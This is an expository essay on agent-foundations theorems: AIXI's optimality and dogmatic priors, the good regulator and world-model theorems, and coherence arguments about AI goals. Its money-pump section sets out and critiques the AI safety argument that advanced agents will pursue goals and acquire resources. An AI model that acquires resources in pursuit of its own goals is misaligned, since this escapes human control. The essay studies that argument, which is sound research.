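Hutter stated these conditions clearly in 2002, but a summary can easily leave them out. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as apparently the first sound and complete theory of a "universal optimal rational agent", and calls it "completely and essentially uniquely defined". *Quantum AIXI* (2025) introduces AIXI as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising", in the sense of an earlier work. A reader who doesn't look up that work could easily conclude that AIXI eventually does as well as possible in any environment.

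### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Take an agent that always presses left, and suppose that some rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The rival must behave differently at some point. Say it presses left twice and then right. Leike and Hutter would construct the following environment:

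1. For two cycles, it sends the observations and rewards after which the two agents part ways.
2. In the third cycle, it checks which button the agent presses.
3. If the agent presses left, it pays full reward forever. If the agent presses anything else, it pays nothing forever.

The always-left agent does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival does not do at least as well everywhere. Any other rival must also act differently from the always-left agent at some point, and the same construction produces an environment where it earns less reward for doing so. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because together they protect the agent against every rival.

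The proof needs different buddy environments for different rivals. A single environment could reward the always-left agent and punish every departure, but a rival might press right only after seeing a red light, which that environment might never show. Separate buddies also make the proof work for policies that no computer can follow, such as AIXI itself. Each buddy stores only a finite history and one approved action, so it is computable even if the policy is not.

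Whether Pareto optimality separates good policies from bad ones depends on the class of environments. If the class contains only one environment, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the best ones for it. Each added environment is another in which a policy might beat a rival. The class of all computable environments is so large that, for every policy and every rival that might dominate it, some environment favors the policy over the rival, so every policy is Pareto optimal. Much smaller classes have the same effect, because the environments needed are quite simple machines with finitely many internal states.

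### The dogmatic prior

Balanced Pareto optimality avoids this objection because it compares weighted averages. But the comparison depends heavily on the weights, which come from the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine changes program lengths, and so changes the agent's prior, meaning the weights it starts with.

Leike and Hutter found a prior that can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "always press left". They start with an ordinary prior and add an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, all reward stops forever, which they call "hell". They give the added environment most of the weight. They call the new prior dogmatic because the threat of hell makes AIXI follow the policy as if it were an ideology.

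A simplified case needs only two hypotheses. On both of them, pressing left pays 0.1 in every cycle.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of always pressing left | Value of switching to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing right leads to hell | 100/101 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pressing right pays full reward | 1/101 | 0.1 | 1 |

AIXI expects a reward of 0.1 from pressing left and 1/101, or about 0.0099, from switching to right, so it presses left and receives 0.1. Both hypotheses predicted this reward, so their weights stay at 100 to 1 and AIXI faces the same choice again. It will still be pressing left after a million cycles, even if the right button would have given it ten times as much all along. Unlimited computing power does not help, because AIXI has already calculated correctly from its weights.

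The dogma has a limit. If pressing left gave a reward of only 0.005, AIXI would switch, since it would have so little to lose. Leike and Hutter's general theorem allows any threshold above zero, and AIXI obeys the policy as long as it expects a reward above the threshold from doing so. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogma in favour of a policy that gets every third digit right holds AIXI to a score of one third, while an agent that guesses at random would average one half.

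This proof relies on an added environment that copies the ordinary prior's predictions, and some classes contain no environment that can do this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to those classes. It pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically under the favoured policy but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and gives the twins far more weight than the originals.

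Unlike AIXI, Solomonoff induction gradually recovers from a bad prior, because it sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly. When the data follow a fixed computable sequence, changing the universal machine changes its number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. AIXI sees only the consequences of what it does, so it learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour but may never learn what would have happened if it had behaved differently.

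The dogmatic machine can be similar to an ordinary one. If it makes hell about 100 times as likely as everything else, Leike and Hutter's formula implies that it needs at most seven extra bits to run any program written for the original machine. Seven bits would lead a predictor to make only a few more mistakes, but they can determine whether AIXI ever tries the other button.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed lifespan, which works as if someone secretly rewired the agent's buttons at random before every cycle. Every action then has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This example is less troubling because it requires a machine on which no program has fewer bits than the agent's lifespan has cycles. For an agent that lives a million cycles, even the simplest environment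 would need a program of more than a million bits.

### How the Legg-Hutter score depends on the machine

The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted average of the same kind, so it has the same weakness. Suppose the machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where pressing left first earns full reward forever and pressing right first earns none. Any agent that starts by pressing left then scores above 0.999, even if it is a brick resting on the left button. Any agent that starts by pressing right scores below 0.001, and that could include an AIXI built on a different machine.

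Rigging the agent's universal machine instead of the measure's has a similar effect. Leike and Hutter fix a measure, choose a computable policy that scores nearly as badly on it as possible, and make AIXI dogmatic about that policy. AIXI's score then comes arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also prove that any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable universal machine. AIXI is guaranteed the top score only when the agent and the measure use the same machine.

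In 2007, Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings depend somewhat on the machine. This greatly understated the problem, because changing the machine can reverse the ranking. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

### What agents can still guarantee

If averages depend on the machine, we can instead ask how well an agent does in the long run. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero over time. This standard does not depend on the weights. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI was once conjectured to meet a strong version of it. But Laurent Orseau showed in work published in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments,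 essentially because it stops exploring.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that a different agent succeeds. It uses Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s:

1. Pick an environment at random, with probabilities given by the current weights.
2. Act for a while as if that environment were certainly the true one.
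3. Update the weights with what happened and pick again.

In the example with two buttons, this agent has a 1 in 101 chance at each draw of picking the hypothesis that the right button is good. After 500 draws the chance that it has still never tried the button is

$$\left(\tfrac{100}{101}\right)^{500} \approx 0.007$$

If the button is good, the agent finds out and gets full reward from then on. A stronger dogma would only delay this. Leike and colleagues proved more generally that for any countable class of environments, such as the computable ones, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class.

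But if the right button does lead to hell, the agent will almost certainly end up there. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the definition compares it with the best any agent could do from its present position, and no agent in hell can get more than zero reward. Leike and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes, along with some minor assumptions about how it discounts future rewards. The average reward per cycle that the agent loses by not knowing the environment then shrinks to zero.

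Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to an agent like AIXI. It meets a weaker long-run standard of optimality, but sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter therefore doubted that anyone should want this kind of optimality. Agents like BayesExp can destroy themselves by exploring, while AIXI can explore too little to learn anything.

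Some newer work lets agents explore much less. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) introduce an agent called AIQI that does not model its environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally picks one at random. They prove that it eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best value available from its position. For a margin of 0.1, if each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, exploring once in a thousand cycles is enough. The random choices matter because Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent can guarantee a margin even slightly below a quarter.

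Kim and Lee's theorem has its own condition, called a "grain of truth", which requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true pattern of its future rewards. That pattern depends partly on how the agent will behave. Kim and Lee also show that AIQI, unlike AIXI, can fail to be self-optimizing in classes where some policy is self-optimizing, if AIQI has to learn from a record of someone else's actions. Each agent therefore has an optimality property that the other lacks, so calling either one "optimal" without saying in what sense is not very informative.

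The same paper mentions a flawed proof from 2023, in which Elliot Catt and colleagues tried to show that a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal. Cole Wyeth pointed out in 2025 that the proof relied on unjustified assumptions. Kim and Lee repair the result by adding random exploration, which leaves a small permanent gap from the optimum.

### Replies on behalf of universal AI

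Leike and Hutter agree that their perverse machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would justify excluding them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find one by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, and showed that his method has no solution. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can translate to and from some reference machine with short programs. That leaves open which reference machine to use, and a machine with a dogma about a simple policy may need only short translations, so it could still be accepted.

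Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a more ambitious reply in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They measure simplicity relative to an observer's "information vantage point", meaning everything the observer already has access to, rather than in an absolute sense. They model this vantage point as a universal machine that can consult a huge store of data. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but it counts as simple for an observer with an internet connection, because a short command can fetch it. They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only to the extent that its program contains information the observer lacks about the data.

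That is a good answer, for prediction, to the charge that the prior is arbitrary. But a dogmatic prior is still a threat, because a dogmatic AIXI may predict everything it sees very well. It is wrong about a button it never presses, and no bound on its prediction errors would reveal that mistake. A defender could say that a realistic store of data would include many people who pressed unfamiliar buttons and survived, which would count against the dogma. This seems plausible, but it needs a theorem about agents to support it.

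The dogma can also fail if AIXI starts with a record of somebody else pressing the right button and doing well. Leike and Hutter's theorem covers only histories that fit the favoured policy, and a single such press rules out the hypothesis of hell. AIXI's success would then depend on having had a good teacher.

Genewein and colleagues, who still use the Legg-Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, say the "big crux" is that neither AIXI nor the score is computable. Uncomputability is a serious practical obstacle, but it is separate from the problem of the prior, since an AIXI with a dogmatic prior would still press the left button even on an infinitely fast computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* accepts that a bad prior can stop AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour, and recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. This helps, though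 the resulting agent is no longer quite AIXI.

### Which tests of understanding readers failed

Nobody tested the readers of Hutter's theorem, so the evidence of what they understood comes from their writing. Most could probably have passed the test of stating the proof's main idea, which is that the policy with the highest weighted average can't have a rival that is never worse and sometimes better, because the rival's average would be higher. Unlike Zagier's mysterious formula, this proof clearly explains why its result is true, in this case that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but it still left people with the wrong impression of AIXI.

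Anyone could repeat Hutter's exact definition of Pareto optimality, so a better check of understanding would have been to ask for an example of an agent that is not Pareto optimal. No such agent exists, but Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the earlier optimality notions had only "recently" been found to be empty. Readers who thought AIXI was self-optimizing in all computable environments could not even restate the self-optimizing theorem correctly, because they had left out its condition.

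Changing the assumptions could have prompted doubts earlier. Hutter himself varied the weights and proved his theorem for any weights above zero. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior is therefore just as Pareto optimal as one with a sensible prior, which should make anyone question how much the property is worth. Varying the agent was less natural. Hutter's proof does not apply to an agent that always presses left, because that agent does not maximize the usual average. The conclusion may still hold for that agent, since a proof shows only that its assumptions are sufficient.

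Applying the method to a new case would have exposed the problem most directly. One such case is the always-left agent with a fixed lifespan. Leike and Hutter show that with a strong enough dogma, always pressing left is the only optimal behaviour for as long as the agent lives. Hutter's 2002 theorem holds for any weights, including the ones that encode this dogma, so it proves that the always-left agent is Pareto optimal. The same argument works for every other policy with a fixed lifespan.

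## Theorems about models and goals in agents

Words such as "model" and "goal" can mislead readers, as "optimal" did in Hutter's theorems about AIXI. Several theorems prove narrower claims than these words suggest, yet researchers have cited them as proof that any capable agent must have a model of its surroundings, or must pursue goals.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps something else steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) regarded the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival. They concluded from their theorem that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

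In their mathematics, the system is in a state $s$, and each state has a known probability. The regulator takes an action $r$, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend on $s$. The action and the state together determine an outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcomes most predictable, which means giving them the lowest possible entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

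Entropy is zero if the same outcome always happens, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible follows a rule $r = h(s)$, where the system's state $s$ determines the regulator's action $r$.

Suppose a thermostat can heat a room, open a window or cool the room, and the weather is the state of the system. The table shows how the room ends up.

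| Weather | Heat | Open the window | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | cold | cold |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | hot | hot | comfortable |

Hot, mild and cold days are equally likely. One thermostat cools on hot days and opens the window on mild days, but on cold days it tosses a coin to choose between heating and opening the window. The room is comfortable five times out of six and cold the rest of the time, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the thermostat always heats on cold days, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

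On mild days, opening the window and running the cooler both make the room comfortable, so a thermostat could choose between them by coin toss without harm. Conant and Ashby would still call this thermostat unnecessarily complex. Without the coin, it follows a simple rule, such as heating on cold days, opening the window on mild days and cooling on hot days.

The general proof works the same way. If a regulator chooses randomly between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall will lower the entropy, so the regulator was not the best. If the actions all lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator doesn't need to choose randomly.

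Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". But this mapping can send every state to the same action. If someone replaces the cooler with a machine that makes the room comfortable in any weather, a thermostat that runs the machine every day satisfies the theorem, even though it ignores the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) makes this point and suggests treating the theorem as a neat result about entropy rather than models. The word "good" is also a stretch. In an example the post borrows from Daniel Scholten, a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350°F counts as good because its outcomes have almost no entropy.

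The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators, despite the word "every" in the title. Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators may do equally well without being models. They also found no natural boundary between models and everything else, after considering examples from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map. They remarked that, by adjusting the definitions, one could seemingly prove "practically any assertion one likes", including the one in their title. They still thought the case their own definition covered was worth stating.

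These qualifications are less well known than the paper's title. The paper has been cited more than 1,700 times, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still presents the theorem as showing that every good regulator must contain a model. It accepts this claim and denies only that containing a model is enough for consciousness. Its argument about consciousness isn't weakened, but a reader would believe that somebody had proved a fact about what is inside regulators. The original paper is hard to follow, which has probably added to the confusion. A comment on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the original paper's notation and had to guess what the theorem was.

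### When an agent has to remember a model

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, thinks the original Good Regulator Theorem paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a piece of mathematics. One of his complaints is that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator has nothing to infer. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) looks for conditions under which an agent would need to store a model.

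In his version, the agent first sees some data $X$ about the state $S$ of the system, and can keep a summary $M$ of $X$. Later it sees $Y$, which determines the decision it faces, and it has to act using only $M$ and $Y$.

Suppose someone sees one of four cloud patterns in the morning. Two of them mean a 30% chance of rain, one means 60% and one means 90%. At noon, she may have to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet is twice as bad as carrying it, so she should carry it if the chance of rain is above 50%. If this is the only decision that can come up, she only needs to remember whether the chance was above 50%.

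Now suppose she might instead have to decide whether to call off a picnic. Calling it off costs 4 and a rained-out picnic costs 5, so she should call it off if the chance of rain is above 80%. She doesn't know in the morning which decision she will face. She now has to remember whether the chance was 30%, 60% or 90%, because any two of these call for different choices in at least one of the decisions. She can still forget which of the two 30% patterns she saw, because no decision depends on it.

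Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. Suppose that the agent makes the best possible decisions while storing as little information as it can, and that any two different sets of probabilities for the state would require different choices in at least one possible decision. Then its summary $M$ corresponds exactly to the posterior $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the states given what the agent saw. Two observations lead to the same summary if and only if they imply the same probabilities.

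This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. A thermostat that does the same thing every day has nothing to remember, so the theorem does not imply that it has a model of the weather. But the conditions are demanding, because a real agent makes mistakes, and if it has spare memory it might store the picture of the clouds and never work out the chance of rain. The theorem also doesn't specify the form of the summary, so the three probabilities could be stored as three arbitrary marks on a piece of paper.

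One reader called the result impressive but admitted that he could not evaluate the mathematics. He took it to show that neural networks trained on very complex tasks will provably build and use internal models, at least under plausible conditions. The proof doesn't mention neural networks. The main gap between the theorem and his conclusion is whether a trained network makes optimal decisions with the least possible memory, which has to be established for that network.

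### Models in the eye of the observer

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) found a sense in which something like Conant and Ashby's title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", is true. They wanted to explain why artificial life researchers have repeatedly been able to build robots that do their jobs with no apparent model.

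Virgo and colleagues count an agent as a good regulator if there is a set of joint states of the agent and its environment such that every state in the set is acceptable and the pair never leaves the set once in it. An observer can then interpret an agent in state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with $x$ in the set. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input, much as a rational person's would if she sometimes forgot things.

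A doorstop is a good regulator in this sense. It has only one state, so the observer must attribute to it a single permanent belief, that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues readily accept this consequence, though they doubt that anyone should take the doorstop's belief seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as she finds clues. On their account, a model depends on the observer as much as on the system. This makes their theorem very general, but it also means that having a model doesn't distinguish a detective from a doorstop. Distinguishing them would require a measure of how trivial a model is, which they leave for future work.

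### General agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more ambitious theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its behaviour reveals how its environment works.

The environment has finitely many states. The agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The chance $p$ that a given action leads from one given state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps the agent must complete in order. The agent does not choose at random, and for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta = 0.2$, for example, it succeeds at least 80%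 as often as the best possible agent would.

Richens and colleagues show how to estimate each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to learn this probability by watching a perfect agent. She gives it the goal of either pressing the red button and then opening the door at most 6 times in 10 pulls, or pressing the blue button and then opening it more than 6 times. The chance of at most 6 is about 35%, so the agent presses blue. If she changes the number from 6 to 7, the chance of at most 7 is about 62%, so the agent presses red. She can infer from this switch to red that the door opens about 7 times in 10. With more pulls, she could find the probability more precisely.

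For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most about 0.08 at a depth of 101 and 0.008 at a depth of 10,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If an event happens one time in a thousand, the error at a depth of 101 could be 0.005, five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet this standard of competence without knowing even roughly how often rare accidents happen.

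The theorem also excludes agents that are optimal only for immediate goals, which concern just the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's behaviour gives no information about the probabilities.

The method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The estimates were still good on average, and they improved with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. This is evidence that the result does not depend entirely on its strict assumptions, at least in a small artificial environment.

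Other assumptions have since turned out to be unnecessary. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see everything. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. This is because an agent in the lever example that tossed a coin between red and blue would succeed at least half as often as a perfect one, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also proved that the theorem holds for less general agents, which only need to handle choices between two sequences of steps.

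In this theorem, a "model" is clearly defined as a set of estimated probabilities with a known margin of error. It is less clear what it means for an agent to "contain" one. Richens and colleagues work only with the agent's policy, the rule that links situations and goals to actions. A huge printed book with the right action for every situation and goal would contain a world model in their sense, because the experimenter could look up the answers to her bets and work out the probabilities herself. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, and that they cannot say what it knows in any deeper sense.

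They present the result as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of the world because the world is its own best model. They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They have proved this for the environments they consider, in the sense that a general agent's behaviour must reflect a great deal of information about the world. But Brooks was writing about how to build robots, and the theorem allows a robot that makes the right choices without any explicit representation inside it.

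### Money pumps and expected utility

Theorems about goals raise a similar difficulty. The usual starting point is an agent whose preferences go in a circle. Suppose it prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with a cherry and $100. A trader sells it a banana for the cherry and $1, then an apple for the banana and $1, then the original cherry back for the apple and $1. The agent now has the same cherry and $97. After 33 rounds, it has the cherry and $1. Philosophers call this a money pump.

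An agent can avoid this pump by having transitive preferences, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used transitivity as one of four axioms in the 1940s. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, such as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
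- **Transitivity:** its preferences never go in a circle.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and N to the same mixture of M and N.

The expected-utility theorem is that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a function $u$, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their average $u$:

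$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the chances of outcome $x_i$ in the lotteries $L$ and $M$. If an agent likes apples best and cherries least, we can set $u$ to 1 for an apple and 0 for a cherry. If it is indifferent between a banana and a 70% chance of an apple (with a cherry otherwise), then $u$ is 0.7 for a banana.

Many people in AI safety have used results like this to argue that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known of them. The argument goes roughly like this:

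1. An agent that violates the axioms can end up worse off by its own standards, as the fruit trader does.
2. Advanced agents will avoid this, because they will notice the problem or because training and competition will eliminate agents that have it.
3. So advanced agents will satisfy the axioms.
4. By the expected-utility theorem, they will then act as if they were maximizing the average of some function $u$.
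5. An agent that does this has goals, and will tend to do what helps it reach them, such as acquiring resources.

Only the step from the axioms to the function $u$ is a theorem. The claim that advanced agents will avoid losses is a prediction, and it is most plausible for losses they encounter, because no competitor will eliminate an agent for a weakness that nobody exploits.

### Whether every behaviour has a goal

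In his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed the last step, pointing out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, let $u$ be 1 for every complete history in which a robot always twitches, and 0 for every other history. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes $u$ perfectly, but nobody would expect it to take over the world's resources.

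Even the fruit trader can be a maximizer if $u$ is 1 for histories in which it trades in circles, and by that standard it has lost nothing. The money pump looks like a disaster only because we assume that the trader cares about fruit and money, which the axioms do not. Shah's objection is similar to the one against AIXI's Pareto optimality, which every agent turned out to have.

Richens and colleagues make a related criticism of Leonard Savage's version of the theorem, which derives both an agent's beliefs and its utilities from its preferences. They note that it may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, even though it has learned nothing about the world. Their own theorem avoids this problem because it starts from the agent's success at goals that someone else has specified.

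The argument from the expected-utility theorem needs an extra premise if we answer Shah by counting only some utility functions. We could require $u$ to be simple, or to depend only on how the world ends up. The second requirement rules out the twitching robot's function if "how the world ends up" excludes a record of the twitching. We would then have to assume that advanced agents will care about things of this kind, and the theorem gives no reason to believe that.

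Katja Grace made a better reply in a 2021 essay, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepted that coherence alone does not imply goals in the ordinary sense. But she argued that an agent that already cares somewhat about outcomes, though inconsistently, wastes effort by its own standards, so it has a reason to become more consistent. As it does, it will look more goal-directed. This seems right for agents that can recognize and change their own inconsistencies.

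It also turns a theorem into a prediction about which way agents will change. Estimating how strong the pressure is requires evidence about how people train and use agents.

### Whether there are any coherence theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the first step. "Coherence theorems" are supposed to prove that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be open to exploitation. Thornley examined the results people cite as coherence theorems and argued that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, connects the axioms with a utility function, but it doesn't involve traders or describe what happens to agents that violate the axioms.

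Money pumps are supposed to fill this gap, but they need assumptions of their own. Thornley focused on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a sculpture, or between the sculpture and the painting plus $10, but prefers the painting plus $10 to the painting alone. Its preferences are incomplete because it can't rank the painting against the sculpture. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the painting plus $10 to the sculpture.

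A trader might try to exploit this agent when it has the painting and $10, by offering the sculpture in exchange for both and then the painting alone in exchange for the sculpture. The agent doesn't mind either swap, but after both it would be $10 worse off. It can avoid this loss by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the painting plus $10, it then refuses the painting alone and keeps the sculpture. The trader's plan fails even though the agent's preferences are still incomplete.

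Defenders can fairly answer that the name doesn't matter much, since they always meant the theorem and the money pumps together. But the combined argument is still only as strong as its assumptions about how agents choose, and Thornley's rule shows that one of those assumptions can fail.

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which every member has a veto, and argued that the members would do better by agreeing in advance which trades to accept. Suppose one trade would give the first member 3 and take 1 from the second, while another would do the reverse. Each member vetoes the trade that would make them worse off, so neither happens. If the trades are equally likely to come up, an agreement to accept both gives each member an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.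 An agent that makes such agreements behaves more and more as if it had complete preferences.

This gives some agents a reason to complete their preferences, but only if they can foresee the trades and commit to their choices in advance. Thornley's agent loses nothing to a trader by leaving its preferences incomplete. It only misses gains that a different agent would have made. Whether training would push an AI system to collect those gains is an empirical question.

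### What would show that a definition is right

These disputes are mostly about whether the mathematics captures what people meant by an ordinary word. A similar question arises when someone writes a theorem for a proof assistant, but in that case the informal claim is usually mathematical too. Alex Altair, who leads a research group on the mathematics of agents, has tried to explain why the problem is so awkward in his field.

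Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as not really mathematics or science. Mathematicians can prove theorems without asking whether their axioms describe anything real, but he wants to understand real agents. Scientists run experiments, but he finds it hard to think of one that would help him. When he was writing, powerful artificial agents did not exist, and he thought existing AI models did not display what he wanted to understand. He believes researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only an understanding of it. He takes as his example the theory of computation, which people developed largely by thinking, before they had electronic computers.

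Several readers were unconvinced. The critic who wrote the longest reply argued that people find out through experiments whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything. Humans and current AI models are both somewhat agentic and available for study, the critic argued, so there would be little reason to trust a theory of agency that explained nothing about either. The critic also thought that computation might be a lucky exception among the many intuitive ideas people have tried to formalize, and asked whether Altair really believed he could settle what coherence arguments prove without any new data.

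Another reader answered that thought alone has produced many foundational ideas, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity and Turing machines. The critic replied that the successful ideas in physics survived because people later tested them. Altair's own view was milder than his essay suggested. By "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, and he said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He plans to apply his theory once it makes strong claims, but after more than three years of work he did not yet have a strong claim to check.

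The theory of computation suggests what a successful formal definition would look like. In the 1930s, several logicians defined "computable" in very different ways, yet their definitions covered exactly the same functions. Nobody has since found a step-by-step procedure that falls outside them. This is strong evidence that the definitions capture the intended idea, and it came without laboratory work, though people had to compare the definitions with every procedure they could think of.

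Researchers agree far less on how to define "model." Conant and Ashby's definition includes a thermostat that ignores the weather, the one used by Virgo and colleagues includes a doorstop, and the one used by Richens and colleagues includes a book of instructions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now use "world model" for things as different as video generators and learned simulators. A theorem about models in one sense cannot settle a question about models in another, even if neither definition is wrong.

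Clear cases can therefore test a definition without an experiment. For example, a definition of "goal" fails if it applies to a twitching robot. Experiments become important when there are no more clear cases to check. If a definition implies that a trained network will keep pursuing an outcome when someone blocks its usual route, researchers can block the route and see whether it does. One reader of Altair's essay gave an example of this kind from the theory of prediction. He had expected language models to be fairly good at Solomonoff-style prediction without special training, and reported that they apparently were, though he called the link to the theory very loose.

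### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

Good definitions may not exist. In a 2018 essay, *Realism about rationality*, the researcher Richard Ngo questioned the belief that a simple but powerful theory describes intelligence. Momentum has a precise equation, he noted, but evolutionary fitness, which is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, may not, since working out an organism's fitness may require describing its whole body and environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, since human minds are messy and so are neural networks, the closest thing to them that anyone has built.

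Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of learning agents, disagreed. She pointed out that biologists routinely study fitness with mathematical models. Fitness, the number of descendants an organism can be expected to have, is a clear enough idea even when the number is hard to work out. She thought Ngo had confused a theory of intelligence with a description of one intelligent thing. We expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents and which shapes are likely, but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. A theory of intelligence would likewise describe the whole range of possible minds, with human brains as one complicated case. She also argued that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because it includes the rules by which people arrive at physical theories.

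A sceptic in the same discussion replied that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method of multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps. Faster methods need only about $n^{2.8}$ or $n^{2.4}$ but are far more complicated. Perhaps strong intelligence also gets more complicated with each improvement.

Kosoy thought this could be true without ruling out a theory. Either there is a best method that people can find and understand, or there is an endless series of ever more complicated ones. In the second case, she expected that mathematicians could prove that the series exists and understand why. She compared present deep learning to early engines, which people built by trial and error before thermodynamics was developed.

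Kosoy's argument is a good answer to the claim that messy brains rule out a simple theory, but a weaker reason to expect one, since something can be fundamental without being simple. If her comparison with Africa is right, we might still learn little about a particular AI system from a successful theory, just as we couldn't use a theory of continents to find harbours.

In a later comment on Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticized, and that he thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

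## Proofs too long for a person to read

The proofs about AIXI and about models in agents are short enough to read, and readers' mistakes were mostly about what the theorems meant. Some computer proofs, by contrast, establish statements a child can understand but are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

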